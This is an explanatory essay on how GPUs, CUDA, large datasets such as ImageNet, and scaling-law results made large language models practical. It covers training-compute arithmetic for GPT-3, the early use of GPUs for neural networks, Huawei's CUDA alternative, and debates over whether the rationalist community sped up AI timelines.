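# GPUs, large datasets and early scaling results as preconditions for large AI models

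## What has to exist before a large model can be trained?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust it until it predicts each token fairly well from the ones before. Chatbots and coding assistants are built on such models. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues at the American company OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model ten times larger than any earlier one of its type. After seeing a few examples of a task, it could translate, answer questions or do short sums without separate training for each.

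The mathematics behind large AI models was already decades old when the first ones were trained. Three newer things made them practical: graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first built to draw video games, which programmers had learned to use for other calculations; very large datasets, mostly gathered from the internet; and ways to pool or rent thousands of these chips. Several research groups then found that networks improve at a predictable rate as they grow, which gave people a reason to pay for larger ones. People still disagree about whether somebody was bound to build large language models once all this was in place, or whether it depended on a few people who would spend heavily on size before there was good evidence that it would work.

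### How a network learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from many small ones. Each small function, or neuron, multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number, usually after a further step such as replacing negative values with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Understanding AI's history of the field's revival, gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. It takes the brightness of every pixel and outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. A language model takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

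The network's parameters are its weights and a few other adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the number of layers and their width, but the parameters' values start out random and are then set by training.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. For language models it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. The loss on a single token is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave it one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) studied models with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would have produced a loss of about 10.8.

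Backpropagation estimates how changing each parameter in a network would affect the loss, and does so for all of them in roughly the time of a few runs. Testing each parameter separately, by nudging it and running the network again, would take billions of runs for one small step in a model with billions of parameters. Backpropagation starts at the last layer and computes a gradient for each connection, which estimates how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate each earlier layer's gradients from those of the layer after it, back to the input. Every parameter moves a little in the direction that reduces the loss, and the cycle repeats with fresh examples. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the method in 1986, although Understanding AI notes that they were not the first to find the basic idea.

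Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication. In a layer of 1,000 neurons that all read the same 1,000 inputs, the million weights form a square table, or matrix, and computing the layer's output means multiplying that matrix by the list of inputs. Processing many tokens together turns the list of inputs into a matrix too. The backward pass multiplies the same kinds of matrices in a different order. The transformer, the 2017 network design used by GPT-3 and most later language models, follows this pattern so closely that Kaplan and colleagues could estimate its operations by counting only the matrix products, with little loss of accuracy. Each entry in the resulting matrix can be computed without waiting for the others, so a chip that does thousands of simple sums at once suits the job far better than one that does a few complicated operations in quick succession.

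### Six operations per parameter per token

Because the work is so uniform, anyone can estimate the cost of training a model before building it. The usual rule is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where training compute means the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token: 2 in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. In the forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass computes two sets of derivatives, each of which takes about as much computation as the forward pass. The first set gives how the loss depends on each parameter, which is needed to update the parameters. The second gives how the loss depends on the values passed between layers, which the algorithm needs to carry the calculation back to the previous layer.

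The rule ignores attention, the step in which a transformer compares the tokens of a passage with one another. Brown and colleagues put attention at under 10% of the total compute for the models they examined. For GPT-3, with passages of 2,048 tokens and layers 12,288 numbers wide, the fuller formula in Kaplan and colleagues gives between 1% and 2%.

GPT-3 is a useful example because its dimensions are public. A standard transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, so 96 layers of width 12,288 give 174 billion. The matrices that turn tokens into vectors bring the total to 174.6 billion, usually rounded to 175 billion. OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, which matches the figure Brown and colleagues report.

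Comparing that number with the speed of a 2010 gaming card shows how large it is. Nvidia released the card, the GeForce GTX 580, that November, and researchers used two of them to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 set off the present boom in neural networks. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 580 1536 MB Review* lists 512 cores running at 1,544 megahertz. If each core does one multiplication and one addition per tick, the card performs 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second, which agrees with the 1,581 billion in the hardware listing *nVidia GeForce GTX 580* (2011). At that rate, one card would need 2 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 6,300 years, to train GPT-3.

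Even this estimate is too optimistic, because it assumes that the GTX 580 never waits for data. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reports reaching 52% of theoretical peak on much newer hardware, and only after careful engineering. At 52% of its own peak, the GTX 580 would need about 12,000 years to train GPT-3. The model also would not fit in the card's memory, since its parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up about 350 gigabytes, more than two hundred times the card's 1.5 gigabytes.

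Narayanan and colleagues also estimate that training GPT-3 on a single V100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia launched in 2017, would take 288 years. That is a great improvement but still far too long to be practical. Their system used 3,072 A100s, the next generation of chips, and sustained 502 × 10¹⁵ operations a second while training a test model with a trillion parameters. At that rate, the computation needed to train GPT-3 would take about a week.

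A 2021 cluster of A100s was more than 300,000 times as fast as a single GTX 580, a gaming card from 2010. Each A100 in the cluster did about a hundred times the work of a GTX 580 at its peak. The remaining factor of 3,000 came from using 3,000 chips, with software that kept them all busy on one model. Even with the better chips, training GPT-3 on a single machine would have taken decades, so someone also had to decide to spend the money to buy or rent chips in bulk.

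*ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, still uses the rule to compare models, but for designs that send each token through only part of the network, it counts only the parameters active for that token. The number of parameters alone is a poor measure of how much computation training takes. By the paper's figures, Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens. That works out at 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, over five times GPT-3's total for a network less than a twentieth of the size.

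### What a power law is

Deciding whether to invest in a bigger model requires knowing both what it will cost and how much better it will be. The important discovery about improvement was that loss tends to follow a power law, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network with 1 million parameters has a loss of 4.00, and that every tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 0.8. Then 10 million parameters give a loss of 3.20, 100 million give 2.56, and a billion give 2.05. Each increase reduces the loss by the same proportion but by a smaller amount (0.80, then 0.64, then 0.51). If each step along both axes of a graph represents a multiplication by ten, these points fall on a straight line. The loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to a power equal to the line's slope,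 here about −0.097.

Measured scaling slopes are shallow. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, so doubling a model's size multiplied its loss by 0.95, provided that data and training time were not limiting it. Halving the loss through size alone would take a model about 9,000 times larger. For many purposes that is a poor return, but it is predictable. A laboratory can train a series of small models, fit a line to their losses and estimate the loss of a much larger one.

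The line has to flatten before the loss reaches zero, as the same paper acknowledges. It also describes average error on text, which doesn't directly show whether a model will be able to do arithmetic. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, cautions that a scaling law may summarise observations without fully explaining what causes them. A laboratory that spent millions on the strength of such a line had good evidence, but no proof, that the pattern would continue.

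### Necessary, sufficient, likely

Histories of AI often mix claims that need different evidence. One kind is the claim that something was necessary. Understanding AI holds that AlexNet would not have succeeded without ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures, and would not have been possible without CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs for work other than graphics. Such claims nearly always have an unstated condition about price and date, because someone with enough money and time could have hired people to label pictures and bought huge numbers of ordinary processors. "Necessary" here means that nobody could have done the job without the thing at a bearable cost at the time.

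AlexNet's history suggests that the ingredients were not sufficient, because someone also had to believe in the combination enough to try it. CUDA dates from 2006 and ImageNet from 2009, and neural networks trained by backpropagation were older than either. Yet the winners of the ImageNet competition in 2010 and 2011 used support vector machines, a rival technique. Hinton's team did not enter a deep network until 2012, when it beat the previous year's winner by 10 percentage points in accuracy.

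Large language models came soon after their ingredients were available. This bears on the claim that matters most for these models, that the ingredients made the outcome likely within a given time. The claim has to specify the time, because a person can sensibly believe that someone would have trained a model like GPT-3 by 2030 but doubt that it would have happened by 2021. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) defends a strong version, on which inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. It cites the telephone, for which lawyers acting for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the same day in 1876, and the modern process for smelting aluminium, which two men discovered separately in 1886. For language models, it estimates that enough computing power for GPT-4, GPT-3's successor, first became available around 2020, two years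 before OpenAI trained it.

The old cases are better evidence than the new one. Gray's filing gives some idea of what would have happened without Bell. The two-year gap before GPT-4 occurred with OpenAI already working in the field, so it cannot by itself show how long the gap would have been without OpenAI.

One camp holds that founders and funders influenced by the rationalist community, the network around the web forum LessWrong that argued early that advanced AI could be dangerous, made large language models arrive earlier. *Shutting down the Lightcone offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) includes a message in which Oliver Habryka, whose team runs LessWrong, wrote that this community and its allies had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". He regretted it, and said he was quite uncertain. Marginal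 Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), written from outside the movement, quoted the passage and praised the movement's influence as remarkable. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) offers some documentary support, reporting that Yudkowsky, the community's best-known writer, inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Thiel, an investor. The other camp replies that the ingredients were already in place. Gamers would have kept paying for faster chips, the web would have kept filling with text, and some other engineer would have noticed that bigger networks worked better. Much of the disagreement is about how many years earlier the models arrived. In the discussion under *Shutting down the Lightcone offices*, one participant put the speed-up at around five years, and another thought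 more than a decade very unlikely, because hardware would by then have become cheap enough for someone to try.

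## Why did graphics chips suit neural networks, and how much depended on CUDA?

A video game has to calculate the colours of a million or more pixels many times a second. The arithmetic is simple, and the calculation for one pixel hardly depends on the calculation for the next. GPU designers therefore put many small arithmetic units on one chip, so that they could draw different parts of the screen at the same time. The matrix multiplication in neural networks divides up just as easily, but researchers took several years to get the networks running well on hardware designed for graphics.

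### Inside a graphics card

A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip in an ordinary computer, can run almost any sequence of instructions quickly. Much of its area is used for things other than arithmetic, such as caches, which keep recently used data close at hand, and circuits that work out what to do next. A GPU has less of both and far more arithmetic units. Each unit is simpler and slower than a CPU core, and groups of them carry out the same instruction at once on different data.

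Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, describe a typical card of the period, Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280. Its 240 cores were grouped into 30 multiprocessors of eight cores each. The cores in each multiprocessor shared 16 kilobytes of very fast memory, and all 240 cores could also use a gigabyte of slower "global" memory. Data moved between the cores and global memory at about 100 gigabytes a second, several times the rate at which a CPU could read from main memory.

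A program for such a card divides its work into threads, each of which applies a short list of instructions to its own piece of data. The threads are grouped into blocks, and each block runs on one multiprocessor, where its threads can exchange results through shared memory. Thousands of threads can be in progress at once, many more than there are cores. Global memory is slow to respond, and the extra threads give the multiprocessor other work to do: while one block waits for its data, it runs another whose data has arrived. The card works best when neighbouring threads read neighbouring locations, because it can then fetch their data together.

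Matrix multiplication fits this design unusually well. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each produces a million entries, and computing each entry means multiplying 1,000 pairs of numbers and adding up the results. This takes about 2 billion operations but involves only 3 million numbers (two million inputs and one million outputs), or nearly 700 operations per number. Adding the same two matrices also involves 3 million numbers but takes only a million operations.

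This ratio determines how busy the cores can be. At four bytes per number, the GTX 280 could move 25 billion numbers a second to or from global memory. Adding two matrices moves three numbers for each addition, so the card could do only about 8 billion additions a second, and its cores would be idle most of the time. In matrix multiplication, the threads of a block can share the numbers they fetch. To compute a 16 × 16 patch of the result, they copy a 16 × 16 piece of each input matrix into shared memory, use every number there 16 times, and then fetch the next two pieces. That comes to 16 operations per number fetched, so global memory could supply enough data for 400 billion operations a second. The two pieces fill only 2 of the 16 kilobytes of shared memory, and larger pieces would allow more reuse.

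The slowest connection was between the card and the rest of the computer. On Raina and colleagues' machine, multiplying two matrices of this size took about 20 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent copying data to and from the card. They reduced this copying by keeping the network's parameters on the card throughout training and sending the training examples over in large batches. Every example in a batch used the same parameters, so the parameters did not have to be copied repeatedly.

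In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) considered which machine-learning methods to try on a graphics card. They ruled out support vector machines, decision trees and several others because these needed to access memory too often. Neural networks seemed a good match, as long as the weights stayed on the card.

### Matrices disguised as pictures

Before CUDA, a programmer who wanted a graphics card to multiply matrices had to describe the job as drawing. Oh and Jung (2004) did this in *GPU implementation of neural networks* for a network that searched images for text. They stored the network's weights and inputs as two textures, the flat images that a game wraps around its objects, and had the card draw a rectangle that filled the screen. For every pixel, the card ran a pixel shader, a short program that normally computes a colour. Their shader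 multiplied a row of one texture by a column of the other and added up the results, so the finished image contained the product of the two matrices.

Their card, a Radeon 9700 Pro from Nvidia's competitor ATI, was about 20 times as fast as a CPU. Creating the textures took nearly nine-tenths of the card's time, so the arithmetic itself was faster still. The comparison may overstate the card's advantage, since the paper does not explain how well the researchers had tuned the CPU program. It also covers only running a trained network, which is easier than training one.

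Steinkraus and colleagues trained a two-layer neural network on a GPU to read handwritten digits, using about twenty different shaders. A shader could set only the value of its own pixel and had no access to what was being computed at neighbouring pixels, so even adding up a row of numbers took several rounds of drawing. With 1,000 neurons in the hidden layer (the layer between input and output), an Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra trained the network 3.3 times as fast as the team's basic CPU program. Intel's tuned mathematics library, running on the same CPU, was 2.2 times as fast as that program. The researchers thought they could have made the GPU version faster if Nvidia and ATI had published more about how their chips' caches worked.

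Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, had similar results with convolutional networks, which look for patterns by sliding small filters across an image. They rearranged the calculation so that each layer became a single matrix multiplication. This made the network 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast on a CPU with a tuned library, and 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast on a GPU. In both studies, the GPU was perhaps a third to a half faster than good CPU code, a small gain given how awkward it was to program.

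A group at Stanford had meanwhile been trying to let programmers use GPUs without dealing with graphics. Buck, Foley and colleagues (2004), in *Brook for GPUs*, extended the programming language C to treat the GPU as a second processor for processing long streams of data. The programmer wrote functions to apply to every item in a stream, and Brook's compiler translated them into instructions the graphics hardware could follow. Ian Buck, the paper's first author, had moved to Nvidia by the time his 2005 paper with Steinkraus and Simard came out.

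### What CUDA took off the programmer's hands

Nvidia announced CUDA in late 2006 and released the first version in 2007. Its basic unit is the kernel, a short function that the programmer writes and the card runs in many threads. In a simple kernel for matrix multiplication, each thread computes one entry of the result. To multiply two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the programmer requests a million threads, and the card divides them among its cores. Each thread uses its own number and its block's number to find the right row and column, multiplies the 1,000 pairs of numbers, adds up the products, and writes the total to memory.

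With CUDA, programmers no longer had to express calculations in terms of textures and triangles. A thread could write its result anywhere in the card's memory, and threads in a block could pass numbers to one another, so a sum no longer took several rounds of drawing. Many researchers did not have to write their own kernel for matrix multiplication, because Nvidia supplied a package of linear algebra routines, which Raina and colleagues used.

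Keechul Jung, who had detected text in 2004 by drawing rectangles on an ATI card, returned to the task with two colleagues once CUDA was available. Jang, Park and Jung (2008), in *Neural Network Implementation Using CUDA and OpenMP*, combined CUDA with OpenMP, a tool for using several CPU cores at once. Their system was about 15 times as fast as a CPU alone, which was no better than the 20-fold gain from the 2004 method, though the two comparisons used different CPUs. For a task this simple, CUDA mainly saved the programmer work.

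Even with CUDA, programmers had to decide how to divide a network into blocks and how to lay out its data so that neighbouring threads read neighbouring locations. Four years after CUDA's release, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues found tuning CUDA code by hand slow and error-prone (*Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, 2011). They skipped much of this tuning because the cache on Nvidia's latest cards made simpler code fast enough. Their program ran two to three times as fast on a GTX 480 as on a GTX 285.

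### Larger networks, old algorithms

The speed-ups were much larger once researchers combined CUDA with newer cards. Raina and colleagues worked with deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. They listed four recent deep belief networks with 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters, and set out to train one with 100 million.

For a single layer with about 600,000 parameters, the researchers' GTX 280 graphics card was 13 times as fast as a dual-core CPU running a highly tuned library. For a layer with 45 million parameters it was 73 times as fast, because larger matrices kept more of the card busy. At that size, the card processed a million examples in 29 minutes, compared with almost 35 hours on the CPU. The researchers wanted to use tens of millions of examples, which would have taken the CPU weeks or months. The card was only around ten times as fast for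 a four-layer network of nearly 100 million parameters, because the network's design split the work into many small matrices. Even so, training it took about a day instead of several weeks.

A Swiss group then used the extra speed to improve accuracy. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used ordinary backpropagation to train simple networks, in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next. They tested them on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. To get more examples, they slightly distorted the training images before each pass. Their best network had 12.1 million weights and misread 35 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The best published results from more complicated methods were 0.39% and 0.40%.

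Training that network took 114.5 hours on one GTX 280. The card did the main calculations 40 times as fast as the computer's CPU, so the same run on the CPU would have taken about half a year. Because the method dated from the 1980s, the paper concluded that better hardware might be doing more for the field than better algorithms. The evidence for this was limited, since the test was small and many methods already scored almost perfectly on it, but the conclusion was an early version of the argument for scale.

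In 2011 the group moved on to convolutional networks, using a computer with four gaming cards, including two GTX 580s, the same model as AlexNet's. The networks lowered the record error rate from 2.87% to 2.53% on NORB, a set of stereo pictures of objects, and from 20.40% to 19.51% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The GPU program ran 10 to 60 times as fast as an optimised CPU version, and the larger networks again gained most. One pass through the training data for a very large network took 35 minutes on a GPU and more than 35 hours on a CPU.

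Cireşan and colleagues also tried making the CIFAR-10 network wider. Going from 100 to 300 filters in each convolutional layer lowered the error from 20.26% to 19.51%, but using 400 gave 19.54%. With only 5,000 pictures in each category, a faster chip couldn't improve accuracy much further.

Others had the same idea. Scherer, Schulz and Behnke, in *Accelerating large-scale convolutional neural networks with parallel graphics multiprocessors*, used CUDA to speed up training by about a hundred times. Raschka, in *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?*, lists four other papers that put convolutional networks on GPUs between 2006 and 2011, all before AlexNet. By then, groups at Microsoft and Stanford and in Germany and Switzerland were using GPUs for neural networks, so the approach did not depend on any single laboratory.

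It is harder to say how much of the improvement since 2005 came from CUDA, because GPUs also became far more powerful between 2005 and 2009, and none of these studies ran the same network on the same card with and without CUDA. CUDA made the new power easier to use, and some of the more complicated programs might never have been written without it.

### Gamers paid for the chips

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), an essay on how available chips influence research, mentions several specialised machines built for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s. Some were promising, but every new version required custom silicon, and demand was too low to cover the cost. By Hooker's figures, developing a new chip typically costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two or three years. In the 1990s, general-purpose CPUs were likely to overtake a specialised chip soon after it went on sale.

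Earlier attempts to use special hardware for machine learning had usually ended in disaster, according to Steinkraus and two colleagues, one of whom had worked on several of them. The machines were expensive and unreliable, and they became obsolete within a few years. Demand from gamers happened to make graphics cards a better option. Steinkraus and colleagues reported that a top card cost 200 to 500 dollars in 2005 because manufacturers made so many of them, and that a new generation came out every year or two and ran the old programs faster.

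CUDA was a riskier investment than the chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, hoped to sell GPUs to scientists for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration. As Understanding AI recounts, investors could see that Nvidia was spending billions on a market worth far less. The share price had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008, but share prices fell almost everywhere that year, so the drop is weak evidence about CUDA in particular. CUDA downloads, however, peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. Board members worried that a corporate raider might try to take over the company.

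Nvidia was not betting on neural networks in 2009. That year, after his group had used CUDA to train a speech-recognition network, Hinton told a conference of about a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards. He then asked the company for a free one, and it refused.

The gaming market would have produced powerful parallel chips no matter who ran Nvidia. Continuing to fund CUDA through years of weak demand looks more like one executive's choice, and another executive might have cancelled CUDA. How much cancelling it would have mattered depends on what researchers could have used instead.

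### Could researchers have managed without CUDA?

One alternative to GPUs was to use many CPUs. In 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network on frames from YouTube videos, and it learned to recognise cats. The next year, as Hooker notes, another team did the same task with a few GPUs (Coates, Huval and colleagues, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013). Google's experiment shows that a rich company could train large networks without GPUs. But university groups did most of the early work, and a group like Hinton's could not have afforded 16,000 cores.

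A rough calculation suggests that waiting for CPUs to catch up would have delayed researchers by five to eight years. That is how long it would have taken to match the 40-fold advantage of the graphics card used by Cireşan and colleagues, who estimated in 2010 that the computing power available for a given price had been growing by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. The true delay might have been longer, because the clock speeds of individual CPUs were no longer rising as they used to, which Raina and colleagues gave as a reason for turning to GPUs.

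Researchers might also have used GPUs without CUDA. The results from Oh and Jung came from an ATI card, and Brook already let programmers avoid graphics programming. AMD, which bought ATI in 2006, released its own version of Brook for its cards in 2007. In December 2008 the Khronos Group, an industry consortium, published OpenCL, a common standard for programming GPUs and other parallel chips. Both were available years before AlexNet. If Nvidia had dropped CUDA, researchers could probably have had a usable substitute within two or three years, though with fewer ready-made routines. However, OpenCL's designers could learn from CUDA, so OpenCL might have appeared later without it. As early as 2005, Steinkraus and colleagues expected graphics companies to make their chips more general, because the companies had strong commercial reasons to do so.

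Google later built its own chips for neural networks, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and used them to train BERT, an influential language model of 2018. Because TPUs need neither a GPU nor CUDA, BERT is good evidence that large models can be trained without Nvidia's technology. It is much weaker evidence that researchers could have done without that technology in 2009, because Google designed the TPU after work on GPUs had already shown that neural networks justified a dedicated chip.

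#### Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models

The most recent test comes from China, where American export restrictions have given companies a strong reason to replace Nvidia. Huawei makes AI chips called Ascend and software for programming them called CANN, which the South China Morning Post describes as Huawei's equivalent of CUDA. In September 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a model that supported CANN at launch, according to Tom's Hardware.

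In December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the chips were already handling substantial live traffic. Over two hours, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then came at about 138 tokens a second. The code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

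Those are good speeds, although the wait is short largely because of caching. The Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (2026), in *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速*, reports that the system had already processed 97.2% of the input tokens, so it could reuse most of the earlier calculations. A typical request would have had fewer than 3,000 new tokens. Zhong Xinlong, an analyst, told the newspaper that simply moving code to Huawei's chips would not make good use of them. DeepSeek had to adapt its calculations, its use of memory and the communication between chips.

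All of this concerns inference, the running of a finished model. Zhong explained that inference is easier to move to a new chip because the weights stay fixed and engineers can tune everything around them. Training also needs a backward pass, memory for the intermediate results it uses, and enough numerical precision to record very small changes to the weights. Steinkraus and colleagues ran into the precision problem in 2005 with an ATI card that rounded numbers to 24 bits. The rounding made no difference to the results of a finished network, but when they trained a network on the card, its error rate was about twice as high because small updates were rounded away.

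The evidence on training is more mixed. OODA Loop's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in major leap for China's AI self-reliance* reports that a team including Huawei used Ascend 910C chips to post-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which means adjusting the model after it has learned from its main collection of text. It adds that Chinese chipmakers had previously struggled with training. DeepSeek has not revealed how much of V4's earlier training ran on Huawei's chips and how much on Nvidia's (Quartz, 2026).

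The clearest case is Huawei's own openPangu-2.0-Pro, which has 505 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as GPT-3. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) reports that Huawei did all the model's pretraining, the main stage of training, on Ascend 910B chips. A large language model therefore doesn't require CUDA. But Huawei had to write a replacement for CUDA, and it had reasons to pay for that work that nobody had in 2007, namely a proven use for the software and strong political motives.

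These cases suggest that cheap parallel chips mattered more than CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming them. Researchers needed some convenient way to use the chips, but several people were working on one, so CUDA's early arrival probably saved the field a few years at most.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. She calls this the hardware lottery, and neural networks are her main example. Backpropagation and convolutional networks both existed by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs were poor at the large matrix multiplications that deep networks need. Many researchers took the disappointing results as a sign that the ideas were wrong. LISP and Prolog, which most AI students had to learn, made things worse because they were good for writing logical rules but clumsy for building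 networks.

On this account, neural networks were lucky that graphics cards suited them, and some other idea may still lack suitable hardware. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to make image recognition cope better with rotated objects. Some of its unusual operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, so testing it at a large scale costs much more than testing an ordinary network. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in repeated steps, because chip designers now tune their hardware for transformers. It adds that this hardware lottery can also speed up progress by concentrating effort on methods that existing machines can run.

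The argument is hard to test, as Hooker acknowledges, because nobody can rerun the history of AI with different chips. Capsule networks might have disappointed people on any hardware. Support vector machines, the main rival to neural networks, are also an awkward case for the theory, because they lost despite having at least some access to the same chips. Steinkraus and colleagues thought them a bad match for GPUs in 2005, but Raina and colleagues mention that another group had put them on graphics processors by 2008.

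The lottery comparison also fits later events poorly. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), an essay on the history of language research, points out that researchers and hardware influence each other. Researchers who write programs that need a certain kind of chip help create a market for it. Gamers had paid for the GTX 280, but by the time of the TPU, neural networks were popular enough for a company to design a chip around them. Each generation of hardware then made large networks cheaper to train, which gave researchers across the field a reason to try larger ones.

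## What did ImageNet prove, and where did enough text come from?

A larger network needs more examples to learn from. With too few, it memorises them and does badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. Cireşan and colleagues ran short of examples in 2011, when adding filters to their network stopped improving its accuracy on small colour photographs. The shortage in image recognition ended when Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton and later at Stanford, had tens of thousands of people check photographs by hand. Developers of language models could get examples much more cheaply, because the text they trained on already contained the right answers.

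### Nineteen years of clicking

As a doctoral student, Li had built Caltech 101, a set of about 9,000 pictures in 101 categories, and checked the pictures herself over a few months. According to Understanding AI, she noticed that recognition programs did better with larger and more varied training sets. When she started at Princeton in January 2007, she decided to build a set covering every kind of object people commonly come across.

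Li took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups words with the same meaning into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy. A husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog, and so on up to mammals. WordNet had about 80,000 noun concepts, and *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) aimed to collect 500 to 1,000 good pictures for most of them.

The team searched for candidate images by typing each concept's synonyms into several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a thousand results, so they also searched for longer phrases ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and for translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them around 10,000 pictures per concept, most of them wrong. Li (2010) put the average accuracy for mammals at 26% in the lecture slides *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, with 80% for the bottlenose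 dolphin and 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar.

Somebody therefore had to look at every picture. Li's slides include an estimate of how long that would take, if three people checked each picture and each person got through two pictures a second:

40,000 concepts × 10,000 pictures × 3 people ÷ 2 pictures a second = 600 million seconds ≈ 19 years

Understanding AI puts the estimate at just over 18 years. Both figures assume one person clicking day and night. At 40 hours a week, the job would take about 80 years.

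Li first tried paying undergraduates to label images. According to *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017), the team also considered having software do some of the labelling, but a dataset labelled by machines could only be as good as the best algorithms of the day. In the summer of 2008 they discovered Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. ImageNet had no pictures that July, 3 million by December and 11 million by April 2010. The labelling involved 49,000 workers from 167 countries and took about two years instead of 18.

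The workers made mistakes and often disagreed, so the team had several people vote on each picture, with more votes for harder concepts. When two people agreed that a picture showed a cat, they were right 97% of the time, but for a Burmese cat the figure was only 83%. For each concept, the team had at least ten people vote on a sample of pictures to work out how reliable the votes were, then collected votes on each remaining picture until it reached a set level of confidence. A separate group of people checked the results and found that 99.7% of the labels were right.

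By August 2014, ImageNet had 14,197,122 pictures of 21,841 concepts, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Li's team had planned 50 million pictures, but ImageNet was still far larger than other carefully labelled collections. PASCAL VOC, the standard benchmark of the time, had about 20,000 pictures in 20 categories. TinyImages, which was also built from WordNet and search engines, had 80 million pictures, but they were only 32 pixels wide and nobody had checked them. Deng and colleagues thought between 10% and 25% were labelled correctly.

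Few researchers had asked for such a dataset. In 2007 a mentor told Li that she had taken the idea too far. The ImageNet paper appeared at a 2009 conference as a poster rather than a talk. Many researchers doubted that their algorithms could make use of so many pictures, and for the next two years their doubts seemed justified.

### Two slow years, then AlexNet

To get people to use ImageNet, Li's team started an annual contest in 2010 with a smaller version of the dataset, which had 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. Teams submitted their programs' answers for a separate set of test pictures, and the organisers scored them by top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the right category was not among the program's five best guesses.

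Eleven teams entered in 2010. The winner, from the Japanese company NEC and two American universities, had a top-5 error of 28.2%. Only four teams entered in 2011, and a team led by Xerox's European laboratory won with 25.8%. Both winning programs measured features that researchers had designed by hand, such as the directions of edges in small patches of the picture, and passed the measurements to a support vector machine. In 2012, the best program of this general type scored 26.2%, so the approach had stopped improving. (Some of the categories had changed, which makes the years only roughly comparable.)

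The 2012 winner was AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. Hsu's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025), a history published by the Computer History Museum, credits Sutskever with the idea. He believed that neural networks would keep getting better with more data and saw ImageNet as a chance to test this. In 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky, who had already written fast GPU code for a smaller dataset, to train one on ImageNet. Krizhevsky trained the network in his bedroom at his parents' house, adjusting and retraining it for about a year.

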